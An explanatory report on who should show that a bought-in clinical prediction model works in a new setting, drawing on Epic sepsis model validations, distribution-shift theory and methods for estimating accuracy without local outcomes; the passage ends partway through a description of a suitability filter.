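# Who must show that an AI model works in a new setting: dividing the duty between developer and deployer, and what contracts can require as proof

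## What does it mean for a bought-in model to be valid in a new setting?

A risk-prediction model is a program that takes recorded facts about a person and estimates how likely an event is, such as a patient falling seriously ill or a borrower defaulting. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn inputs into outputs, using past cases whose outcomes are known. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and sells or licenses it, and is called the vendor where its role as seller matters. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work. Often the deployer can neither look inside the model nor retrain it.

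Hospitals are a well-documented case of organisations using bought-in models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2025 survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. Among those using predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records system, 68% had models from other outside developers, and 55% reported developing their own. The researchers suspect, however, that much of this "self-developed" AI is a commercial model with local modifications.

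Suppose a district hospital buys a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer trained it on intensive-care records from large teaching hospitals, where 20% of patients developed sepsis. The district hospital wants to use it on general wards, where 2% do. The model calculates a score from a patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and a nurse gets an alert if the score is above a cut-off. The developer's test results look excellent, but the hospital needs to know whether those results give it any reason to act on the alerts.

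A bought-in model is valid in a new setting if the evidence supports relying on its outputs for a stated use there. The setting covers the patients, the equipment, the workflow and the period of use. A model is therefore valid only for particular uses in particular settings.

### Construct, internal and external validity

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, split the question into three parts.

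A model has construct validity if its output measures what people take it to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm for identifying patients who need extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Among 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, it under-identified Black patients because the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients, so predicting spending more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

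A model has internal validity if the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting where the developer gathered it. Mukundan and colleagues use the term more broadly than researchers who apply it only to causal claims. Leaks are a common reason models lack internal validity. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that a sepsis model's training records can include the antibiotics that doctors started because they already suspected sepsis. Such a model will do well in testing but be of little use on a ward, because its alerts arrive once the diagnosis is obvious.

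External validity, the part that matters most to a buyer, is whether the support for a model carries over to the people, circumstances, period and workflow in which the deployer will use it. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its construct validity is well supported because the disease has visible signs and specialists' diagnoses provide a sensible standard. A clinic with blurrier photographs or different patients would still need its own evidence before using the software to decide on referrals.

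Some new settings differ more than others from the one where the evidence was gathered. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, imagine a heart-disease model built on patients in Manchester hospitals. Using it in hospitals across the UK extends it to a wider population of the same kind, while using it on people who visit their family doctor moves it to a separate population, where a different process generates the data. The sepsis model's move from intensive care to general wards looks more like the family-doctor case, even though both settings are in hospitals.

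Real failures do not always fit neatly into one of the three. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that estimated the risk of death for pneumonia patients receiving usual hospital care. Its builders wanted to know who could safely go home, and they stated their assumption that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. The assumption failed for patients with asthma, who survived more often than others in the data because hospitals tended to admit them straight to intensive care. Sending them home would have removed that care. The model's estimates could therefore be accurate for patients treated in hospital without identifying who could safely go home.

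The term "externally validated" causes confusion in sales material. In medical statistics, "internal validation" means testing a model on the population it came from, for example on a random set of patients kept out of training. "External validation" means testing it on patients from another time or place. A vendor can truthfully describe a model as externally validated after one such test. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) object to that usage in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because a single external study covers one place and period and cannot show that the model works elsewhere.

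### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a developer built or tested a model on and the cases it is used on. X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard types, three of which matter most here.

- The inputs change: P(X) moves while P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the inputs, stays put. This is covariate shift. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones. A 75-year-old with certain readings carries the same risk in both hospitals, but the developer may have had few 75-year-olds to learn from.
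- The outcome becomes more or less common: P(Y) moves while sick patients, and healthy ones, look the same as before. This is label shift, or prevalence shift. The drop from 20% sepsis to 2% is an example, if septic patients on the wards resemble those in intensive care.
- The relation between inputs and outcome changes: P(Y|X) itself moves, so that identical readings now mean a different risk. This is concept shift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives two ordinary causes, differences in standards of care between centres and patient factors that nobody recorded.

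The remedy depends on which one has happened. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs look different there and apply the usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training cases resembling the new patients. The correction barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The right fix is to calibrate the measurements. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* reports a similar result in real data. Models trained at one hospital generally did worse at others, and correcting for differences in the inputs recovered little of the loss.

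Butler and colleagues add that several of these shifts usually occur together in healthcare. It is therefore better to check for each of the bulleted types than to choose one as the diagnosis.

### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

The figure developers quote most often is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

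A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% go on to have the event. A model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 makes every patient appear to be at negligible risk, but the AUC is still 0.91 because the order of the patients has not changed.

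Nobody divides by 100 in practice, but a change of setting can do something like it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) uses the example of a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate moving to one with 20%. If septic and non-septic patients each look the same in both places, Bayes' rule multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by one constant:

(0.20 / 0.80) ÷ (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25

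A patient whom the model puts at 30% really has a risk of about 49%. The ranking, and so the AUC, is untouched.

EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital during or after heart surgery, erred in the opposite direction. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper cites data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted 5.6% mortality on average and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no steady decline, so a hospital monitoring only the AUC would have missed the overprediction.

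A developer's assurance that it has calibrated the model is not enough either. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports that, on a childhood pneumonia benchmark, a standard correction fitted on validation data reduced the average calibration error on the official test set only from 0.172 to 0.169. The error increased in 9 of 26 runs. The buyer has to ask which data the developer used to fit the calibration and which data it used to check the result.

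A high AUC can still be misleading. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) also describe a model that detected hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched on scanner model, manufacturer and the priority of the order. Most of the model's apparent performance had come from who the patients were and how the hospital handled them, and another hospital may well handle them differently.

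### The same model with far more false alarms

Nurses do not see an AUC. They see alerts, and what they care about is how many are real. That depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of septic patients who trigger an alert, specificity is the share of non-septic patients who do not, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

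Suppose the sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients in each setting.

| | Teaching hospitals' intensive care | District hospital's wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| True alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 14% |

The model is the same in both columns. A vendor who says "two out of three alerts are correct" is right about intensive care, but a buyer who expects the same on the wards will find that a much smaller share are correct.

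The effect is easy to reproduce outside medicine. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), about 95% of one detector's detections were correct, on average, in two pools of data where the target was common. In a pool where the target made up only 10.5% of items, 18.3% of its detections were correct, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula above.

The hospital still needs to test the model, because this calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and they often don't. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity, with specificity tending to be lower where the condition was more common. If specificity on the wards were 95% instead of 90%, false alerts would fall from 98 to 49 and about 25%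 of alerts would be right. The hospital can use the calculation to foresee a large drop before it signs anything, but it needs data from its own patients to find out how large the drop is.

A figure of 14% is not necessarily a failure either. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) argue that the cut-off for acting should come from medical judgement about the harm of each kind of error. For the ovarian cancer model, a common cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, and clinicians from different countries favoured cut-offs anywhere from 5% to 40%. The sepsis model on the wards gives about six false alerts for each true one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alert leads to, which the developer cannot judge from a distance. It may be well worth it if each alert takes two minutes of a nurse's time and a blood test, but probably isn't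 if each alert starts the patient on strong antibiotics.

### What each party knows and controls

The hospital needs two kinds of information, which Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) call upstream and downstream in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Upstream information is what the developer holds about how it built and tested the model, and downstream information arises where people use it. For the sepsis model, the division is roughly as follows.

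| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Holds the records and knows how staff labelled them | Has a summary at most |
| Weights | Holds them and can change them | Can only run the model |
| Past tests | Has all the results, including poor ones | Has what the developer discloses |
| Updates | Decides what changes and when | May not learn of a change |
| Local cases | Has none unless the hospital shares them | Holds the records |
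| Outcomes | Has none unless the hospital shares them | Can establish who really had sepsis |
| Workflow | Can only assume one | Decides who gets alerts and what they do |
| Alert threshold | Usually suggests a default | Chooses it, where the product allows |

Many deployers don't have all the information listed in the deployer's column. Kalkar and colleagues note that often nobody collects the downstream information. A hospital may have thousands of patient records but no reliable data on which patients had sepsis or what nurses did when an alert came.

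The row on updates is also weaker for the buyer than it looks. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify, from public documentation and ordinary access, that the model in service was the one the provider had evaluated. This finding is only suggestive for hospital software, because a contract might require more documentation or access.

The hospital can learn a good deal without the developer's documents. It can run the model on past patients whose outcomes it knows, a procedure called local validation, and count how many alerts were right. But it cannot tell whether a bad result comes from different monitors, a different definition of sepsis or a leak in the original training data. Even after a good result, it cannot be sure that next month's version will behave the same way. The developer can explain the model's history in detail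 but cannot say what share of alerts will be right on wards it has no data from.

Neither the developer nor the deployer alone holds all the evidence that the model works in the new setting. Mukundan and colleagues propose that the developer supply evidence of the model's capabilities and known limits, and that the deployer justify using the model locally and the way it acts on the output. In practice, clinicians may assume that someone has already done both. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a qualitative study from a European network, found that most physicians saw themselves as users who should not have to verify a tool. Many assumed that "the hospital" or "the manufacturer" had taken care of it. That assumption would have been wrong at the hundreds of US hospitals that used the Epic sepsis model before anyone had independently evaluated it.

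## What has happened when models were used where nobody had tested them?

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside that software and gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic gave the model's AUC as 0.76 to 0.83.

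### The 2021 test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. The researchers also calculated what would happen if staff got an alert at any score of 6 or more, which is within Epic's recommended range.

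- The model alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%.
- It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.
- About 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.
- It caught 183 patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

The last figure is probably the best guide to the model's usefulness, because an alert about a patient already on treatment adds little. Those 183 patients were 7% of everyone with sepsis.

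The Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as one possible cause, since the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital. It adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

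### Why the two AUCs were so far apart

The move to a new hospital explains at most part of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two other reasons in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

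Other results fit this explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Cull and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.83 from the same model when they defined sepsis by diagnosis codes. In a second Michigan study, in 2024, researchers tested the model on one set of patients and varied the cut-off time for the predictions they counted. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they stopped at the first blood culture order.

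Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the 2024 study, suspected that some of the model's inputs, such as antibiotics, reflect the clinician's suspicion of sepsis. This is the leak that Lasko and colleagues warned about, in a product that hundreds of hospitals had bought.

### How Epic replied and what it changed

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It said the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said that each health system has to tune the model before use, and that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

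A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off.

Epic later cited evidence of benefit to patients, including a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. A model with a mediocre AUC could help patients if its alerts make staff act sooner, but Dutta and colleagues consider this study weak. It compared deaths before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who are newly alert to sepsis may record more mild cases, which makes the death rate look better.

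In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that the new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection together with organ dysfunction (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Epic also now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents obtained by the news site STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

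More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, by which time 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. Epic supplied these figures to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### The new version at different hospitals

The 2026 study, which shares two authors with the 2021 one, covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each system had retrained the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off for each site at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

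| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests of the new model had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a reasonable guide to the AUC.

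They did not show which cut-off to use. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. The last row of the table also matters, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can produce one. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had any reliable score.

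Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system that had not yet decided whether to use the model. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters and then ran it without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on the one Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, and 0.85 under one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. Depending on the definition, the number of patients who counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. For predictions of Sepsis-3 within eight hours, the AUC also varied by care setting, from 0.90 in emergency departments to 0.82 on inpatient wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

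A model's measured performance can depend on how it is calculated, even when the model, patients and definition stay the same. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. They ran the new version of the model without any local training.

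They first used the common method, which gives each hospitalisation a single score. For a patient who develops sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For anyone else, it is the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. But the method ignores false alarms that occur long before a patient's sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off an alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

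The researchers then evaluated the model every hour, taking its highest score from the past two hours and checking whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUC dropped to 0.62, and false alerts rose from six to 24 for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated this practice, the AUC fell to 0.53, because muting alerts after an early false alarm could hide a later real one. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window, but it is closer to what a nurse on shift would experience.

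### What Epic could have known and what only hospitals could

Epic could have found the old model's worst problem in its own data. It knew that antibiotics were an input and that its labels came from billing codes. It could have recalculated the AUC using only scores from before treatment, as the Michigan researchers later did, and would probably have seen a large drop. Epic explained that the Sepsis-3 definition did not exist when it developed the first model. But the definition came out in 2016, two years before the model's release, so Epic had time to test the model against it.

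Epic could not have known which cut-off would catch 60% of cases at Emory, how quickly Michigan's laboratory returns blood counts, or whether a hospital's nurses have time for eight assessments per case. Each hospital had to find this out for itself, and a silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham is a good way to do it.

Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the old model did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A single hospital cannot discover that pattern from its own records. Epic had hundreds of customers running the same model, so it was better placed than any of them to organise a comparison across hospitals, though it would have needed their outcome data.

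And nobody could have tested the model on COVID-19 patients in 2018.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology systems among the documented failures because their performance fell substantially in hospitals whose patients and data differed from those used in training.

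In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed one way a model can perform worse at a new hospital, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. A network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time, so it could do well on a mixed test set partly by using the source, rather than signs of disease in the lungs, to predict pneumonia. A model trained on images from both places had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

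A developer can miss this completely if it tests on a random sample of the data it collected for training, because the shortcut works just as well there. The problem also occurs outside hospitals. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. Random-sample tests overstated performance by 0.14 compared with tests on phones absent from the training data, and by 0.41 compared with tests on people absent from it.

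### A model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University built on its own hospital's records from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio, two of which had no hospital attached. The patients were in a different state from Duke's, and some were treated during the pandemic. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites, about as good as at Duke.

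This is evidence that a model can keep its ranking ability in a new place, though the test used past records and was not independent, since the researchers worked mostly at Duke and at Cohere Med. The result also does not remove the need for local work. A preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows that when each department sets its cut-off so that 20% of alerts are right, the model catches 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at one of the stand-alone departments, which had the highest AUC of the four.

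### How many hospitals test, and which ones don't

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals and found that 65% used AI or predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

Newer figures look better. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias, as Healthcare Dive reported. But a hospital could count towards those totals without having tested most of its models. The share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%, according to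 *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a silent trial on 198,494 encounters to a quick check in a spreadsheet.

AHCJ's *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. Nong and colleagues suggest that some hospitals may skip testing because of its cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, or a belief that nobody requires it. The survey did not establish how much each of these matters.

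Another reason is that people assume someone else has done the testing. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, researchers interviewed 55 people in and around hospitals in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden. One radiologist said that the tools in daily use are all certified and "I don't think it's our job to question" their validity. The radiologist had no time to check them and assumed that somebody responsible had vetted every program on the desktop. The researchers disagree, because they think current certification suits AI poorly and so leaves quality control to the users.

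No vendor in the interviews makes the opposite assumption, but Epic's 2021 statement comes close. It defended the model by saying that analysis and tuning "needs to occur prior to real-world deployment", in Jercich's paraphrase, and it left each health system to choose the cut-off. A radiologist who trusts the certificate and a vendor who counts on local tuning can both act in good faith while nobody tests the model. Hospitals often divide the job further. Three-quarters of those in the ASTP survey said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI.

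## Can a developer prove in advance that a model will work in a new setting?

A developer cannot prove before the sale that its sepsis model will work on a buyer's wards, so the buyer needs a local test. With enough test cases, the developer can put a firm limit on the model's error for new patients from the same source as the test patients. For patients from anywhere else, the limit depends on an assumption about how the two settings differ, and nobody can check that assumption fully without outcomes from the new setting.

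### What 10,000 test cases can prove

Suppose the developer runs its finished model on 10,000 patients, picked at random from its own hospitals' records, and the model gets 8% of them wrong. That is the measured error. The true error is the share the model would get wrong over an unlimited supply of patients from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often a test on n cases makes a model look better than it is by ε or more:

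P(true error − measured error ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Score each test case 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The measured error is the average of the n scores. The expected value of each score is the true error, e.
2. Call the sum of (e − score) over all the cases the shortfall. The test flatters the model by ε or more exactly when the shortfall is at least nε, which is the same as exp(s × shortfall) being at least exp(snε), for any positive number s. A positive quantity with average A reaches a level L with probability at most A/L. The probability is therefore at most the average of exp(s × shortfall), divided by exp(snε).
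3. If the cases are independent, that average is the product of n separate averages, one for each case. Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most exp(s²/8), because a score always lies between 0 and 1. The limit is then exp(ns²/8 − snε). It is smallest when s = 4ε, which gives exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% with n = 10,000 gives ε = √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012. The chance that a test of this size understates the true error by more than 1.2 percentage points is therefore at most 5%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the true error is below 9.2%. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be 3.9 points. The result holds for any model, however complicated, and using it doesn't require examining the model's internals.

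The proof holds only if the developer finishes the model before the test. A developer that tries fifty versions on the same 10,000 patients and sells the best one can't use the 1.2-point margin. The cases must also be independent, which hourly scores from one patient are not. Platte and colleagues attribute the inflated results of their random-sample tests in the mines to a lack of independence. They had cut long recordings into overlapping segments, so near-copies of the training data ended up in the test data.

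The first step doesn't hold in a new setting, because the expected value of each score is the error at the developer's hospitals. That error is the e in the formula. Testing a million patients from the same hospitals would shrink the margin to about 0.1 points, but the margin would still be around the error at those hospitals rather than the error in the new setting.

### A bound for the new setting

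Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does cover a new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the two parties collect more records, it is:

error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + ½ × divergence + λ

The first term is the one the developer can measure and limit as above.

The divergence measures how far apart the inputs in the two settings are. Two models of the same type as the one for sale, such as two networks with the same structure but different weights, may disagree about patients more often in one setting than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two disagreement rates that any such pair of models can produce. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which patients had sepsis. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier on records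 from both hospitals to tell which hospital each record came from. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the estimated divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error (old setting plus new setting) that any single model of this type could achieve. It is small if one such model works well in both settings. Calculating it requires correct answers from the new setting, which is why *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable".

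The proof compares the model for sale with the best joint model, the one that achieves λ. In the new setting, the error rate of the model for sale is at most the joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of divergence, their disagreement rate there is at most half the divergence higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

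The bound can be very loose. Suppose two hospitals are identical and the outcome is hard to predict, so that even the best possible model is wrong 5% of the time. The divergence is zero and the model's error is the same in both, but λ is 10%, so the bound is ten points too high. The X-ray networks described earlier could almost always tell where an image came from. Half the divergence would therefore be close to 1, which would put the bound near or above 100%, where it rules nothing out. A model may still do well on images whose source is easy to identify.

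*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) also argues that λ is usually intractable to compute and makes the bound too conservative. It offers another bound, whose last term is the distance between the two settings' labelling rules, which link inputs to correct answers. Doctors at two hospitals can at least discuss whether they would diagnose the same patient the same way, but they would still need local outcomes to measure the distance.

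Ben-David and colleagues expected the labelling rules to differ little in practice. One of their examples is a spam filter that moves from one group of email users to another person, and people generally agree on what is spam. The assumption is harder to defend for sepsis, because Mass General Brigham had more than twice as many cases under the broadest definition as under the narrowest.

### Two hospitals with the same records and different outcomes

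Suppose a sepsis model flags any patient whose pulse, temperature and white cell count are all high. Two hospitals, North and South, are thinking of buying it. Each sends the developer 1,000 patient records without outcomes, and the two sets are identical. But many of South's patients have just had surgery, which can raise all three readings without any infection, and the model has no input for surgery.

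| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 80 | 20 |
| Patients not flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Unflagged patients who have sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Model's error | 4% | 10% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80% | 20% |

Any estimate of the share of correct alerts that the developer calculates from its own data, the model and these records will be the same for both hospitals. The true shares are 60 points apart, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 30 points for at least one of them.

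If the developer's own hospital has the same figures as North, the model's old error is 4% and the divergence is zero for both buyers. Only λ differs, at 8% for North and 14% for South, so the bound is 12% for North and 18% for South. Both bounds are correct, but neither hospital can tell which applies to it until someone finds out which patients had sepsis.

More records wouldn't help. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that when two explanations fit everything observed, further observations of the same kind cannot show which is right. But finding out what happened to 20 flagged patients at each hospital would almost certainly reveal the difference.

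*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Someone who knows everything about the old setting and about the inputs in the new one can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in the new setting only if a further assumption fixes P(Y|X) there, meaning the probability of each outcome given the inputs. So no method that estimates accuracy without outcomes from the new setting works for every kind of distribution shift.

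Even the choice between two standard assumptions can greatly change the answer. Suppose a third hospital runs the same model and gets 30 alerts per 1,000 patients instead of 100.

- Under covariate shift, fewer patients have these readings, but each patient who does still has an 80% chance of sepsis. Then 24 of the 30 alerts are right.
- Under label shift, sepsis is rarer, but septic patients look as they did before and so do the others. The 30 alerts are what the hospital would see if 10 patients had sepsis and the model flagged 8 of them, along with 22 of the other 990. Then 8 of the 30 alerts are right.

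The hospital could calculate the answer if it knew which kind of shift had occurred. It cannot tell this from the alerts, so someone has to know or find out why there are fewer of them.

### Estimating accuracy without local outcomes

Outcomes are often slow or expensive to collect, so researchers have built methods that estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. These methods rely on the model's confidence in its predictions.

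Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence. It works as follows.

1. Run the model on old cases with known answers and record how confident it is in each prediction.
2. Find the confidence level that makes the share of cases below it equal to the model's error. If the model got 10% of cases wrong, this is the level with 10% of cases below it.
3. Run the model on the new cases. The share that fall below the same level is the estimated error. If 18% do, the estimate is 18%.

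In tests on image and text benchmarks, the method was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for an image classifier tested on a newly collected version of its benchmark, and by 2.7 points for satellite images. The errors were much larger on four datasets whose images showed kinds of object that were missing from the training data but belonged to the same broad categories. The average error on these datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. This is a serious weakness for buyers, because a hospital with unfamiliar kinds of patient needs an estimate most.

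Garg and colleagues also studied a simplified problem resembling the X-ray shortcut, in which a model relies partly on a genuine sign of the outcome and partly on a feature that often accompanies the outcome. They proved that their method estimates accuracy correctly however much the link between that feature and the outcome weakens in the new setting. But if strong instances of the genuine sign become rarer, the method overestimates the model's accuracy.

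*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives a decision instead of an estimate. The developer supplies the model and labelled test data, and the deployer supplies unlabelled cases. The two agree on a margin, which is the largest drop in accuracy they will accept.

1. For each case, the filter takes twelve measurements of the model's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two answers.
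2. Using labelled cases that the developer has set aside, it learns to predict from these measurements whether the model is right.
3. It applies this predictor to the developer's test cases and to the deployer's cases, and averages the results to estimate the accuracy on each.
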